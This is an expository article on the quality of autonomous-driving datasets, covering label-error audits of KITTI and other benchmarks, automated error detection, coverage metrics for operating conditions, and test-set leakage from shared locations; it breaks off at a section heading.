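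Nearly every driving dataset contains samples that are not independent. Treating the 40,000 labelled frames of nuScenes as independent would put the ceiling on the frequency of an unseen condition at 3/40,000, or 0.0075%. But the weather hardly changes within a 20-second scene, so for weather the number of independent samples is at most the number of scenes, 1,000, and the ceiling rises to 0.3%. Even 1,000 is too high, because many scenes come from the same afternoon. The number of independent samples also depends on the question. Forty frames of a pedestrian walking past shops give a perception model somewhat different views, but all of the same person in the same coat.

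Changes over time also weaken these limits. A dataset with three million independent samples, collected evenly over five years, limits the probability of an unseen event to about one in a million per sample if the event was equally likely throughout. If a new kind of vehicle appeared on the streets in the last month, only 50,000 samples could have included it, so the limit is sixty times higher. The data provide no limit for a vehicle that goes on sale after the recording ends. Similarly, when a company moves into a new city, its existing miles are samples of the old streets, and the formulas can be applied to the new streets only if there are other grounds for believing that the two are alike.

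## Audits of the labels in driving datasets

The formulas for unseen events assume that everything in the recordings is counted. But developers count labels, and a pedestrian who is plainly visible in a recording may not have one. A search of the labels for people in yellow coats would miss an unlabelled pedestrian wearing one. A missing label in the training set can also teach a model to ignore the pedestrian, because training usually treats unlabelled parts of an image as background. If the label is missing from the test set, the evaluation counts a correct detection of the pedestrian as a false alarm and does not penalize a model that misses the pedestrian.

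To measure how often this happens, someone has to label the same recordings again, more carefully, and compare the results. Several teams have done this for public datasets.

### Two early checks

Roboflow (2020), a company that makes software for image datasets, hand-checked 15,000 images from a dataset published by the online school Udacity. Thousands of students were using the dataset to build an open-source self-driving car. Roboflow found problems in 4,986 images (33%). Thousands of vehicles, hundreds of pedestrians and dozens of cyclists had no label, and 217 images had no labels at all even though they showed cars, trucks, street lights or pedestrians. Other images had boxes around nothing, duplicate boxes or boxes that were far too large. Roboflow sells software to people with such labeling problems and doesn't define what it counted as a problem, but it released the corrected labels,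 so anyone can compare the two versions.

Companies that record driving every day often buy labels from outside vendors and have their own experts audit only some of them, because checking them all by hand is too expensive. *Finding Label and Model Errors in Perception Data With Learned Observation Assertions* (2022), by Kang, Arechiga and colleagues at Stanford University and the Toyota Research Institute, describes Fixy, a program that shows auditors where to look for errors.

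To find objects that the annotators missed completely, Fixy runs a detection model over the lidar data and links overlapping boxes into tracks, each following one object from frame to frame. It discards every track that contains a human label and ranks the rest by how much they resemble real objects. A high-ranking track is probably an object the annotators overlooked.

Fixy learns what is convincing from labels the company already has, by measuring how common each box volume and each speed is for each class of object. Kang and colleagues give the example of a truck that the model detected in two successive frames. The box volumes of 44.8 and 45.9 cubic metres get likelihoods of 0.37 and 0.39, and the speed of 2 metres per second gets 0.21. The track's score is the average of the logarithms:

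(ln 0.37 + ln 0.39 + ln 0.21) / 3 = −1.17

A false detection whose box changes size between frames gets a lower score and ranks lower on the list. Averaging makes short and long tracks comparable.

On a public dataset from the ride-hailing company Lyft, which a commercial vendor had labelled and vetted, the team found errors in 32 of 46 scenes. In the scenes with errors, 69% of Fixy's ten highest-ranked suggestions were real errors, compared with 32% to 39% for engineers' hand-written rules. The team also exhaustively audited one 15-second scene of the institute's data and found 24 objects without any label. Fixy's top-ten lists, one for each class, contained 18 of them. Fixy also found a motorcycle that the institute's auditors had missed. The motorcycle was close to the car but visible for only a fraction of a second between other vehicles.

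Fixy has a weakness with corner cases. It ranks objects with ordinary sizes and speeds highest, so an object that labelers missed is likely to rank low if it has an unusual shape. It also can't list an object that both the labelers and the detection model missed.

### Pedestrians in KITTI

The Udacity and Lyft checks counted images and scenes with errors, so they don't show what share of the objects had a bad label. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025) counted objects in *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, using a method they call Rechecked. They checked only pedestrians in 1,497 images from KITTI, a German dataset from 2012 still in wide use.

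Annotators first drew boxes around every human they could find. Eleven people then answered whether each box contained a real human, and eleven answered what the person was doing. KITTI has separate classes for cyclists and seated people. The share who chose "human" multiplied by the share who chose "walking, running or standing" gives the probability that the box holds a pedestrian. Boxes that caused disagreement went to more annotators, and the average box ended up with 48 answers.

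The original dataset had 896 pedestrian labels in these images. Penquitt and colleagues found another 228 pedestrians with no label and 156 with badly placed boxes. That count covers only people at least 25 pixels tall, with at least a 50% probability of being pedestrians, outside the areas that KITTI's makers marked to be ignored. With other choices about size, certainty and ignored areas, the number of unlabelled pedestrians ranges from 42 to 683.

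As a group, the low-quality procedures for rechecking labels added more errors than they removed. When eleven annotators answered only the question "Is the object a pedestrian?", the corrections introduced several hundred new errors. That question took 38 seconds of work per box, compared with 125 seconds for the full set of questions.

### Eleven votes per object

In September 2026 the same group published a much larger re-annotation. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, covered all seven main classes in KITTI's 7,481 training images. They also covered Cityscapes, another set of street scenes, and two collections of everyday photographs, COCO and Pascal VOC. The project used 5,000 hours of paid annotation, divided into small tasks:

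1. Three annotators in turn look at an image for one class, say cyclists, and click on every cyclist that has no mark yet, including doubtful ones. Clicking is easier than drawing a box, so they can concentrate on finding objects.
2. One annotator draws a tight box around each marked object, and another checks or corrects it.
3. At least eleven people look at the box and choose a class or "can't solve". Unclear objects can collect up to 44 votes.

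Experts then merged duplicate boxes. For the Cityscapes training images, annotators saw the existing boxes and only added what was missing.

The votes form a soft label, which records the share of annotators who chose each class. If eight of eleven choose "car" and three choose "van", the soft label is 73% car and 27% van. An ordinary label would be "car" and would not show that the annotators disagreed.

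Part of this disagreement arises because some objects are hard to classify. Penquitt and colleagues had three experts rate how likely each of about 200 KITTI objects was to belong to a given class, and sorted the ratings into "clearly", "maybe" and "not". A single expert's rating fell into the same group as the three experts' average only 74% of the time. The researchers deliberately overrepresented doubtful objects, so agreement on ordinary objects should be higher.

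The wording of the task also affects the votes. Annotators labeling kitchen objects in COCO chose a class 90% of the time when the interface suggested it and 73% of the time when it did not. The suggestion did not raise agreement in KITTI. The team adjusted the soft labels to reduce this bias.

To check their own work, experts counted the visible objects in 600 images from each dataset (500 for Cityscapes) and noted which objects lacked a label.

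| Dataset | Original labels | New labels | Visible objects missing before | Visible objects missing after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 39,597 | 63,348 | 41.5% | 11.6% |
| COCO | 36,781 | 51,487 | 13.1% | 6.1% |
| Pascal VOC | 31,561 | 34,262 | 18.6% | 9.3% |
| Cityscapes | 62,649 | 65,856 | 11.1% | 3.8% |

The new labels are clearly better but still incomplete. They even lack some objects that the original annotators found. In KITTI, 849 boxes existed only in the original labels, and reviewers accepted 594 of them as valid.

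### How many labels KITTI is missing

Penquitt and colleagues labelled every visible object in KITTI's images, which raised the count from 39,597 to 63,348. Most of the increase arises because KITTI's makers openly chose to mark parts of many images as "don't care" regions and label nothing inside them. Of the 22,710 objects with no original label, about 71% lie in these regions.

The count also depends on how large and clear an object must be to be included. The table adds up the team's figures for their two parts of KITTI and shows percentages of the original 39,597 labels.

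| Objects counted as missing | Whole image | Outside ignored regions |
|---|---|---|
| Any height, at least 50% of votes | 22,710 (57.4%) | 6,650 (16.8%) |
| At least 25 pixels tall, at least 50% of votes | 4,530 (11.4%) | 1,865 (4.7%) |
| At least 40 pixels tall, at least 80% of votes | 961 (2.4%) | 397 (1.0%) |

The 60% increase and the 2.4% are both correct, because the increase covers all visible traffic without a label, down to cars a few pixels high, while the 2.4% covers only large, unmistakable objects. Even the 2.4% includes ignored regions. The 4.7% is probably the fairest figure by KITTI's own rules, which set a minimum height of 25 pixels.

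For safety, the strict count matters more than the 60% because it covers objects close to the car. KITTI's camera has a focal length of about 720 pixels, so an adult 1.7 metres tall appears 40 pixels high at about 31 metres. A car travelling at 50 km/h needs roughly 28 metres to stop, assuming a one-second reaction and firm braking on a dry road. At 80 km/h it needs about 57 metres, where the same adult appears 21 pixels high. The strict count is therefore reasonable for city streets but too lenient for faster roads.

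The ignored regions are harmless only if the training software skips them. If it treats them as background, it uses some 16,000 real objects as examples of what the model should not detect.

Badly placed boxes are a more common serious error than missing labels. Under the strict setting, 2,174 KITTI objects (5.5%) have a badly placed box, more than twice as many as have no box. Another 479 have the wrong class. A model trained on misplaced boxes learns the wrong outlines, which matters when the car has to pass close to something.

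Pedestrian labels may be missing more often than the average suggests. In the 1,497 images of the Rechecked study, 42 pedestrians outside the ignored regions and at least 40 pixels tall had no label, at 80% certainty. The larger re-annotation found 87 such omissions across all classes in a subset with the same number of images and pedestrian labels, where pedestrians make up only 11% of the original labels. This comparison is rough because the two projects used different procedures.

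*From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention* (Kassem Sbeyti, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar overall result from a separate team. Three researchers relabelled 97 KITTI images, adding 430 boxes and removing 41, which raised the total from 566 to 955. Nearly all the added boxes were for cars that were small, largely hidden or cut off by the edge of the image.

They also measured how well boxes fit the corrected ones, dividing the area that two boxes share by the total area they cover. KITTI's original boxes scored 84.7%, and boxes from a detector trained on the original labels scored 86.9%. A model can end up more accurate than its training labels if the annotators' placement errors are partly random. Random errors tend to cancel out over thousands of examples, but consistent omissions do not.

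### Finding label errors automatically

Most methods for finding label errors follow the same steps. A detector runs over the images, and software compares its boxes with the labels. Wherever the two disagree, either the detector or the label is wrong. The software ranks the disagreements by how likely the label is to be wrong, and people review them in that order, starting with the most likely label errors.

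The ranking is essential. On KITTI, reviewing every detection that matches no label would uncover practically all the errors, but only 1.8% of the alarms would be real, or about one in 56. The simplest ranking uses the detector's own confidence. Penquitt and colleagues compared it with three more elaborate methods:

- Loss inspection uses the loss, the number that training tries to reduce. It measures how strongly the detector's output conflicts with the label for each object and flags the largest conflicts. It needs a detector that first proposes regions and then classifies them.
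- ObjectLab gives each image a score for the quality of its labels. To rank single boxes, the team multiplied the detector's confidence by one minus this score, so confident detections in badly labelled images come first.
- MetaDetect trains a second model to estimate whether a detection is correct. If a detection looks correct to this model but matches no label, the label is suspect.

The results below are F1 scores, which combine precision and detection rate and are high only if both are high. The broad set contains every KITTI label error that received at least 50% of the votes. The strict set contains only errors that are at least 40 pixels tall and received at least 80% of the votes.

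| Ranking method | Broad set, Grounding DINO | Strict set, Grounding DINO | Broad set, Cascade R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector confidence | 59.3% | 28.8% | 29.3% |
| ObjectLab | 36.9% | 25.4% | 24.5% |
| MetaDetect | 24.3% | 40.7% | 23.1% |
| Loss inspection | (22.9%) | (7.2%) | 22.9% |

The scores in parentheses come from Cascade R-CNN, because loss inspection doesn't work with Grounding DINO.

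On the broad set, the detector's confidence score alone beat all three methods by a wide margin, and it also came first on the other three datasets. Much of its lead on KITTI comes from using Grounding DINO, a detector that finds objects from a written class name. Grounding DINO was not trained on KITTI's labels, so it has not learned their omissions. With Cascade R-CNN, which was trained on them, confidence leads by only a few points.

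The order changes on the strict set, where MetaDetect leads by 12 points. An alarm for a real but smaller unlabelled car seems to count as false on this set, which penalizes a ranking that puts any confident detection first. MetaDetect learns from the original labels which detections tend to be right. Those labels leave out most tiny objects, so it probably learned to rank large ones higher. A developer who cares mainly about nearby objects could reasonably choose MetaDetect, despite its poor result on the broad set.

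All these scores somewhat overstate how well the methods would work in practice, because each method ran at the threshold that gave its best F1 score. Finding that threshold requires knowing the true errors.

Earlier papers mostly tested such methods on artificial errors, which researchers create by deleting, shifting or renaming good labels. Penquitt and colleagues conclude that methods which did well in those tests struggle with real errors, but they base this on a comparison with published results and did not run the methods on both kinds of error side by side. A plausible explanation is that random deletion mostly removes the labels of ordinary objects, which a detector finds easily, whereas people overlook small and half-hidden objects, which detectors overlook too.

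Better ranking can't reveal label errors on objects the detector never proposed, and the Rechecked study measured how many errors are missed for this reason. Of 330 pedestrians with a missing or badly placed label, one detector's boxes covered at most 186 and another's at most 260, even with every low-confidence box included. When smaller pedestrians were also counted, up to 66% of the errors were missed.

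Human reviewers also need guidance when correcting boxes. Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues asked 120 people to correct a detector's boxes in KITTI images. Half of them saw box borders coloured by how uncertain the detector was about the box's position. This group's boxes fitted slightly better (89.0% overlap against 88.3%), and they took 24.8 seconds per image instead of 26.7. Without the colours, people mostly adjusted boxes that were already good. The gain in fit was clearest on harder images, but across all images it was no longer statistically significant after the team allowed for the quality of the detector's boxes. People also edited boxes marked as certain less often, so they may miss errors in boxes the detector is wrongly certain about.

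### Checks by vision-language models

A vision-language model can do part of the reviewer's job because it takes in images and text and answers in text. *AutoVDC* (Vasa, Ramadwar and colleagues, 2025), from Mercedes-Benz, used a conventional detector to find disagreements with the dataset's labels. It then showed a vision-language model the relevant part of the image with the box drawn on it, and asked whether the box contained the named object and fitted it well enough.

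Most of the tests used artificial errors. On KITTI, with about 30% of the labels corrupted, general-purpose models were good at spotting wrong classes but much weaker on misplaced boxes. GPT-4.1 caught 95% of the wrong classes and 59% of the misplaced boxes that the detector passed on to it, while DeepSeek-VL2 caught 1% of the misplaced boxes. These models date from early 2025 or before, and current ones may well do better. A small Llama model went from catching 14% of misplaced boxes to 90% after training on corrupted labels with written explanations, although the team had created those training errors in much the same way as the test errors.

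On unaltered KITTI labels, the trained system's precision was 55%, compared with 94% on the corrupted data. It flagged 71 labels, and people confirmed 39 of them as real errors, mostly boxes around objects that were completely hidden. Precision fell partly because false alarms make up a larger share of the flags when there are fewer errors to find.

Vasa and colleagues could not measure how many real errors the system missed, because nobody had relabelled their test images. These images were about a tenth of KITTI, so as a rough guess they contained about 300 errors, a tenth of the strict errors that Penquitt and colleagues counted outside ignored regions. If so, the 39 that the system found are a small part of the total, though Vasa and colleagues had already removed heavily hidden and cut-off objects, which left fewer errors to find.

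Deleting flagged labels automatically can also remove corner cases. In one test, the trained model removed 696 of 758 artificial errors, along with 46 valid labels. Vasa and colleagues write that wrongly removed labels often belong to rare or ambiguous cases, which look like mistakes because they are unusual. They recommend that people review the labels the model flags. They also point out that a detector can learn a consistent labelling error, in which case it won't disagree with the wrong labels and the vision-language model will have nothing to judge.

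### What bad labels do to test scores

Errors in test labels change a detector's score even when the detector stays the same. When Vasa and colleagues corrupted KITTI's test labels, their detector's average precision fell from 38% to 22%. Average precision summarizes precision across all detection rates and, in most of these tests, across object classes. After the trained model removed most of the bad labels, the score rose to 33%.

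The corrected KITTI produced much larger changes. Penquitt and colleagues scored the same detectors against the original labels and the new ones, using only new labels that received at least 80% of the votes.

| Detector | Trained on KITTI's original labels | Score on original labels | Score on corrected labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-DETR | Yes | 78.5% | 27.3% |
| YOLOv8 | Yes | 74.7% | 26.7% |
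| Faster R-CNN | Yes | 65.3% | 26.7% |
| Grounding DINO | No | 29.2% | 39.4% |
| YOLO-World | No | 19.9% | 24.4% |

With the labels in KITTI corrected, the scores of the detectors trained on that dataset fell by more than half, while the scores of the two not trained on it rose. Grounding DINO replaced RT-DETR as the top detector, although RT-DETR had led by a wide margin on the original labels. On the other three datasets, the detectors' scores changed by less than ten points and their ranking changed little.

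The main reason for the fall is that these detectors learned from KITTI's labels to leave out whatever the annotators had left out. Each of these omissions counts as a miss under the corrected labels. Grounding DINO was already detecting many of the omitted objects, so detections that counted as false alarms under the original labels now count as hits.

RT-DETR's score on large objects also fell, from 80.2% to 44.4%, so small objects don't fully explain the drop. Box placement probably contributes, because the score rewards close overlap and the original boxes fit imperfectly. The class definitions may also contribute. The score gives each of the seven classes equal weight, and the number of labelled seated people rose from 222 to 1,030, so a detector that had few examples of seated people is now tested on many more.

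Penquitt and colleagues describe the fall in scores as overfitting, meaning that the detectors learned their training data too closely to do the actual task well. Their retraining experiment suggests only that each detector does well on labels that follow the rules it trained on. When they trained RT-DETR on the corrected labels, it gained 34 points on the corrected test and lost 44 on the original one, and the other two detectors showed the same pattern. The fall by itself therefore doesn't prove that the original RT-DETR couldn't detect nearby traffic. The team notes that an independent comparison would need a third set of labels or a different task.

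A high score on a test set is weak evidence if the same annotators, following the same instructions, labelled the training set, because the score can't show what both sets leave out. Developers can check for these omissions by relabelling a random sample of test images with a more careful procedure, which costs much less than relabelling everything.

### Public datasets and company data

All of these counts except Toyota's come from public research datasets, and most come from a single dataset that is 14 years old. No robotaxi company appears to have published an audit of the labels it trains on. The 13 Toyota Research Institute scenes in the Fixy study are a partial exception, but the team's precision tests on this data concentrated on a scene that had already failed an internal audit. The 24 missing objects in one scene therefore can't be used to estimate an error rate.

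A company's labels could be better or worse than KITTI's. A company can pay expert auditors and correct its labels continually. Kang and colleagues found that a model trained on the institute's audited labels did better than one trained on Lyft's. But a company also labels far more data, often under pressure to do it cheaply, and commercial vendors produced the Lyft labels too. The audits establish which errors to look for and how to measure them, but a developer still has to measure the error rate on its own data.

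The audits concern boxes around objects, and none of these teams examined whether the recorded paths that end-to-end models imitate were good. A label audit also can't show which conditions are missing from the recordings.

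## Measuring how much of the operating conditions a dataset covers

A dataset with perfect labels may still have no recordings made in rain. To find such gaps, a developer lists the conditions in the ODD and checks which ones occur in the recordings. The dataset's coverage is the share of listed conditions that occur. Researchers have proposed many ways to calculate it, and the percentages depend heavily on which conditions are listed.

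### Attribute grids and pairs of conditions

The simplest list is an attribute grid, which gives each attribute of the ODD a few possible values. An ODD with four kinds of weather, three light levels, five road types and three pedestrian densities has 4 × 3 × 5 × 3 = 180 full combinations, such as rain at dusk on a narrow street with many pedestrians. With more attributes, collecting every combination soon becomes impossible. Including each value at least once takes only five scenes in this example, but the dataset might then show rain only in daylight.

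Combinatorial testing, a method from software engineering, asks for something in between. In its most common form, every value has to occur at least once together with every value of each other attribute. The example has six pairs of attributes, which give

(4 × 3) + (4 × 5) + (4 × 3) + (3 × 5) + (3 × 3) + (5 × 3) = 83 pairs of values

Each scene contains six of these pairs, so a small set of scenes can cover them all. Weather and road type alone form 20 pairs, and each scene can contain only one of those, so the set needs at least 20 scenes. Twenty are enough if the developer chooses the light levels and pedestrian densities carefully. Such a set scores 100% for pairs but lacks 160 of the 180 full combinations. It also contains at most 80 of the 201 combinations of three values.

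The argument for covering only pairs of conditions, or slightly larger combinations, comes from ordinary software. *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019) cites studies in which testing all combinations of two to four inputs found more than 90% of software failures, and warns that such testing can miss faults that need a larger combination. It is unclear how well that figure applies to learned perception. A single picture of a child in fog covers a pair of listed values, but whether a model detects the child also depends on the child's size, pose, clothing and distance.

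Gladisch, Heinzemann and colleagues, in *Leveraging combinatorial testing for safety-critical computer vision datasets*, applied the method at the German car supplier Bosch to images of a child crossing in front of a car. Their grid had ten attributes, including time of day, fog, road surface and how strongly the pedestrian stands out from the background. After they excluded combinations they assumed were impossible, such as a wet road without reflections, 9,216 combinations remained. An open-source program found 21 test cases that together contain all 321 possible pairs of values. Covering every combination of three values takes 73 test cases, and covering every combination of four takes 210.

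The team's eight existing scenarios contained 175 of the pairs, or 54.5%, and the program listed 15 more scenarios that would supply the rest. When the team drew cases at random instead, 21 cases missed about 28 pairs on average, 50 missed about three, and 100 sometimes missed one or two. Recorded driving probably misses more pairs, because some driving conditions are much rarer than others. If rain and night were independent in nuScenes, rain at night would make up about 2.3% of the labelled frames, and adding a third condition that holds 5% of the time would reduce that to about one frame in 900.

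Some scores mix single values and pairs. *WM-Cov* (2026), a method for judging sets of simulated tests, uses

coverage = α × (weighted average coverage of single attributes) + (1 − α) × (coverage of pairs)

where the developer chooses α and the weights. In the example with 180 combinations, five well-chosen scenes contain every single value but only 30 of the 83 pairs. With equal weights they score 68% if α is 0.5 and 94% if α is 0.9.

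### Two questions about recorded driving

An attribute grid compares the recordings with the ODD, but a developer's catalogue of scenario categories can also fail to describe what is in the recordings. In *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database*, de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024) therefore ask both how much of the ODD the collected scenarios cover and how much of the recorded driving they cover.

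For the first question, they count tags, such as "truck" or "vehicle alongside on the left", within each scenario category. Suppose the developer wants at least n examples of each tag in each category. If a category has N scenarios with a given tag, that combination scores

min(n, N) / n

and the coverage is the average over all combinations. Examples beyond n earn nothing, so a million scenarios of a car following another cannot make up for missing cut-ins.

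They tried this on highD, a set of drone recordings of German highways, using 18 tags and ten categories. The recordings yielded more than 200,000 scenarios. With n = 10, coverage was 100%. With n = 100, their counts give 96.6%, because nine of the 180 combinations have too few examples. The average doesn't show that nearly all of the shortfall is in one kind of risky manoeuvre. In eight of the nine combinations, the car itself is changing lanes while another vehicle is beside it or is also changing lanes. The rarest of these eight has only 12 examples.

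The same recordings were incomplete for categories with a probability of 0.0001, according to the coupon-collector test. The two results are compatible because the 18 tags are coarse and leave out a great deal. None of the tags describes weather, light or the road surface, so the score doesn't measure how well the recordings cover those conditions.

For the second question, de Gelder and colleagues checked whether at least one scenario was in progress at each recorded moment, and found that one was about 75% of the time. During the rest, no nearby vehicle fitted any of the ten descriptions, or there was no other vehicle. Adding a category for "no vehicle ahead" would raise the score to 100%. Using very coarse categories would do the same, as in the coupon-collector test.

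Two further metrics measure how many vehicles near the car play a main part in some scenario, and for what share of the time. Every vehicle within 10 metres ahead in the same lane played one at some point. Vehicles two lanes away never did, because no scenario category gives them a role. An erratic driver two lanes away would therefore count as uncovered, however much data the developer collected, until someone added a category for such drivers.

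Additional categories describe more of the recordings, but rare categories contain few examples, so the score for the ODD tends to fall. Mistakes by the software that finds scenarios also affect measured coverage. For example, if it reports a cut-in that did not happen, both the moment and the vehicle count as covered. De Gelder and colleagues do not specify what percentage would be high enough.

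### The 81.52% estimate for inD

Tags divide traffic into a fixed number of categories, but speeds and distances vary continuously, so a developer who wants to express their coverage as a percentage needs another way to define the total. Glasmacher, Schuldes and colleagues (2023), in *Acquire Driving Scenarios Efficiently*, estimated that total from the data in inD, a set of drone recordings of German intersections.

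They described each road user's trip through an intersection by two numbers, the speed on entering and the speed on leaving. Each trip is then a point on a plane. They drew an ellipse around each point and treated the area inside as covered. Overlapping areas count once, so the total grows quickly at first and then slows down. They fitted a curve to this growth:

V(x) = a × (1 − e^(−b·x^c))

Here x is the number of trips, V is the covered area, and b and c set the curve's shape. The curve flattens out at a, which estimates the area that traffic would fill if recording went on forever. After 13,599 trips, the covered area was 81.52% of that limit.

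Developers can also use the curve to roughly estimate how much more data they need. If c were 1, reaching 95% would take about 24,000 trips, and reaching 99% would take about 37,000. If c were 0.5, reaching 95% would take about 43,000 trips.

The 81.52% figure accounts for only two speeds, so a cyclist's trip through an empty intersection and one past a child at the kerb count as the same point if the speeds match. Glasmacher and colleagues also point out that if a team records only in daytime, the result holds only for daytime. The figure depends on the chosen size of the ellipses too, and the fitted curve overestimates coverage when they are large.

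The team also tried the method on an internal dataset of about 1.6 million trajectories, a few of which contained errors. The curve never settled, because the rare errors kept adding new area. The team suggests using this to detect bad data. But a real and very rare manoeuvre would have the same effect, so someone would have to check the outliers before deleting them.

### Labelling conditions with SCOUT

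Most of these scores require someone to label the conditions in each scene. *Towards Dependability Metrics for Neural Networks* (2018), an early proposal to score driving data by pairs of conditions, requires such labels. Labeling every scene is a lot of work for a large fleet. In *SCOUT* (2025), Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues from Stanford University and the self-driving company Nuro trained a small model to do it.

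Their list of conditions comes from an American study of human drivers, which sorted dangerous interactions into types such as a car turning across another's path. SCOUT answers yes or no for 68 of these types. The team trained it in stages:

1. A mostly automatic program designed by experts labelled 10,000 scenes of 5 to 15 seconds each.
2. The team trained a vision-language model on 8,000 of these and had it label another 80,000 scenes.
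3. They trained SCOUT to reproduce the vision-language model's answers. As input, SCOUT takes features that the car's perception system has already computed, so it does not have to process the video again.

On the 2,000 scenes left over from the first stage, SCOUT's average F1 score was 0.80, compared with 0.84 for the larger vision-language model. Training SCOUT on 10,000 scenes instead of 80,000 lowered its score to 0.70. SCOUT takes 7.3 seconds per scene, the larger model takes 69.4 seconds, and a person takes 10 to 15 minutes. Processing 90,000 scenes would therefore take about 180 hours of computing with SCOUT, 1,700 hours with the larger model, or at least 15,000 hours of human work.

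Yildiz and colleagues treat the labels from the first stage as if people had made them, so the scores partly measure agreement between two programs. Average accuracy is also a poor guide to how well SCOUT would find gaps. Suppose a type of conflict occurs in 10 of 90,000 scenes, and the model finds eight of them but also wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. It would report about 98 examples, 90 of them wrong, and the developer would conclude that the dataset covers this conflict well. A person would need to check a sample of the flagged scenes for each rare type before relying on the count.

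### A knowledge graph of what a planner has seen

A developer can also check how often the training data contained a scene like the car's current one. Braat, Buermann and colleagues (2025) did this in *What Did I Learn?* for nuPlan, a public dataset for training planners. They turned each moment into a knowledge graph, a network whose nodes are lanes, crosswalks and vehicles, and whose links show relations such as which vehicle is on which lane. Software then searched each graph for nine patterns, including a straight road, a roundabout and a vehicle ahead.

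If a scene's exact set of patterns occurs c times in the training data and the developer considers n occurrences sufficient, the scene's coverage is min(n, c)/n. Braat and colleagues multiply this by one minus a complexity score because they assume that a model needs more examples of busy scenes than of simple ones. They call the result "competence".

The car was on a roundabout in 287 of the 179,144 scenes from Singapore and in 50 of the 72,480 from Boston. About 2.8% of all scenes matched none of the nine patterns, and the team marked them as unknown. In one of these, the car seems to be in a parking lot.

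### The wrong proportions

A dataset is representative if its conditions occur in the same proportions as in the ODD. Coverage does not guarantee this. Mühlenstädt and Bause (2026), in *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving*, compared 17,000 real scenes from six American cities with 2,050 scenes they generated in a simulator. They searched both sets for 18 patterns of vehicles. In one, the vehicle ahead leaves the lane at an intersection and suddenly reveals whatever is in front of it. This pattern appeared in 8.2% of the real scenes and 0.3% of the simulated ones. On a checklist, it would count as present in both sets, although the simulated set contained only about six examples.

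Wrong proportions distort test results. Moustafa, Bieshaar and colleagues, in *A Concept for Requirements-Driven Identification and Mitigation of Dataset Gaps*, write a model's overall risk as the sum over all groups of conditions of

(share of the group) × (expected loss within the group)

Suppose a detector misses 20% of pedestrians on rainy nights and 1% otherwise, and rainy nights account for 2% of the pedestrians the car will meet. The overall miss rate is 1.38%. In a test set where rainy nights account for 0.2% of pedestrians, the same detector would miss 1.04%. A developer who knows the true shares can correct the test result by reweighting it, provided the test set has enough rainy nights to measure the 20% miss rate.

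Developers often include a higher proportion of rare cases in training data than occurs on the road, so a single dataset cannot easily serve both for training and for measuring averages. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026), which concerns aircraft, proposes checking whether the data is representative before checking which combinations of conditions it covers, because adding data to correct the proportions would change the mix of combinations. But adding data later to fill in missing combinations would disturb the proportions again. The paper's order works if the developer repeats the first check after the second, or keeps separate datasets for measuring averages and for testing rare combinations.

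### Test scenes from streets in the training data

A test set can also be too similar to the training set. This can cause data leakage, where training gives a model information it would not have in real use, which makes its test score too high. *Improving Image Data Leakage Detection in Automotive Software* (2024) notes that near-identical video frames are one source. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes how software can find them by reducing each image to a short code and comparing the codes.

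Keeping whole scenes together, as nuScenes does, prevents this, but training and test scenes can still show the same places because the cars drove along the same streets many times. According to *Localization Is All You Evaluate* (2023), 85.5% of nuScenes test samples lie within 5 metres of a training sample. In Argoverse 2, another public dataset, the figure is 41.9%. A model meant to draw a map from its cameras can instead recognize the place and reproduce the map it memorized. When the researchers divided the data by location, some models lost more than 45 points of average precision.

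Poh, Rösch and Stiller (2026), in *Don't Test Where You Trained*, found the same weakness in models that plan the car's path. In NAVSIM, a standard test for end-to-end driving, 89.6% of test scenes lie within 4 metres of a training scene. They made a new split in which only 0.2% do, trained models on each split, and compared them on 7,941 scenes that were in neither training set. They scored the models from 0 to 100 on collisions, leaving the road, close approaches and progress.

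| Model | Trained on original split | Trained on geographic split | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 87.5 | 81.4 | 6.1 |
| Latent TransFuser | 81.0 | 77.2 | 3.8 |
| DrivoR | 93.2 | 89.7 | 3.4 |
| Ego-MLP (no cameras or lidar) | 64.3 | 62.8 | 1.5 |

Ego-MLP cannot recognize a place, so the drop in its score indicates how much of a model's drop comes from other differences between the training sets. For DiffusionDrive, the share of scenes with a score of zero rose from 5.4% to 10.6%. Its score fell by 6.9 points where a training drive in the original split had passed the same spot in the same direction, and by 0.7 points elsewhere. Some models trained on the original split predicted roads outside the cameras' view.

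Experiments that removed Pittsburgh from the training data have produced different results. Poh and colleagues cite an earlier one that found no drop in DrivoR's score on a test with partly re-rendered scenes. In their own experiment, two other models tested on recorded scenes each lost about 11 points in Pittsburgh and less than one point in other cities. It is still unclear whether the drop also occurs in re-rendered scenes.

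Whether the overlap is a fault depends on what the developer wants to know. A robotaxi that works only on streets its company has mapped may legitimately benefit from having been trained on them. The original split is then a reasonable test for unchanged streets, but it overstates how well the car would drive in a new district or on a familiar street where roadworks have moved the lanes.

### Conditions nobody listed

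All of these methods start from attributes that somebody chose, so a dataset can score high and still lack something left off the list. The person in a yellow raincoat could be missed this way. The Bosch grid has an attribute for contrast with the background, but a bright yellow coat would probably count as "high contrast", which sounds easy to detect. SCOUT's conflict types and the nine patterns for nuPlan don't include clothing.

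Adding the missing attribute can change the score a lot. In the example with 83 pairs, a dataset might contain them all but show only pedestrians in dark clothes. If the developer adds clothing as a fifth attribute with four colours, the number of pairs rises to 143. The same dataset contains 98 of them, so its coverage falls from 100% to 69%.

Scenes that match nothing on the list partly solve this problem by showing what the list lacks, as the parking lot in nuPlan and the uncovered quarter of highD did. Mühlenstädt and Bause found that their 18 patterns accounted for only 62% of road users. But an unusual scene often matches an ordinary category too. For example, a car following a truck with a loose ladder counts as covered because it matches the category of a car following a truck.

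Computed features reduce the need for a list of categories. Mühlenstädt and Bause trained a network to place similar traffic scenes close together, so that a developer can look for empty regions. The network's input was still a chosen set of facts, such as each road user's type, speed and distance from others, so it cannot distinguish between pedestrians who move in the same way. Measuring density in the feature space of a perception model avoids this restriction because the input is the image itself, but training may also have led the model to discard details that matter.

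### Coverage and failures

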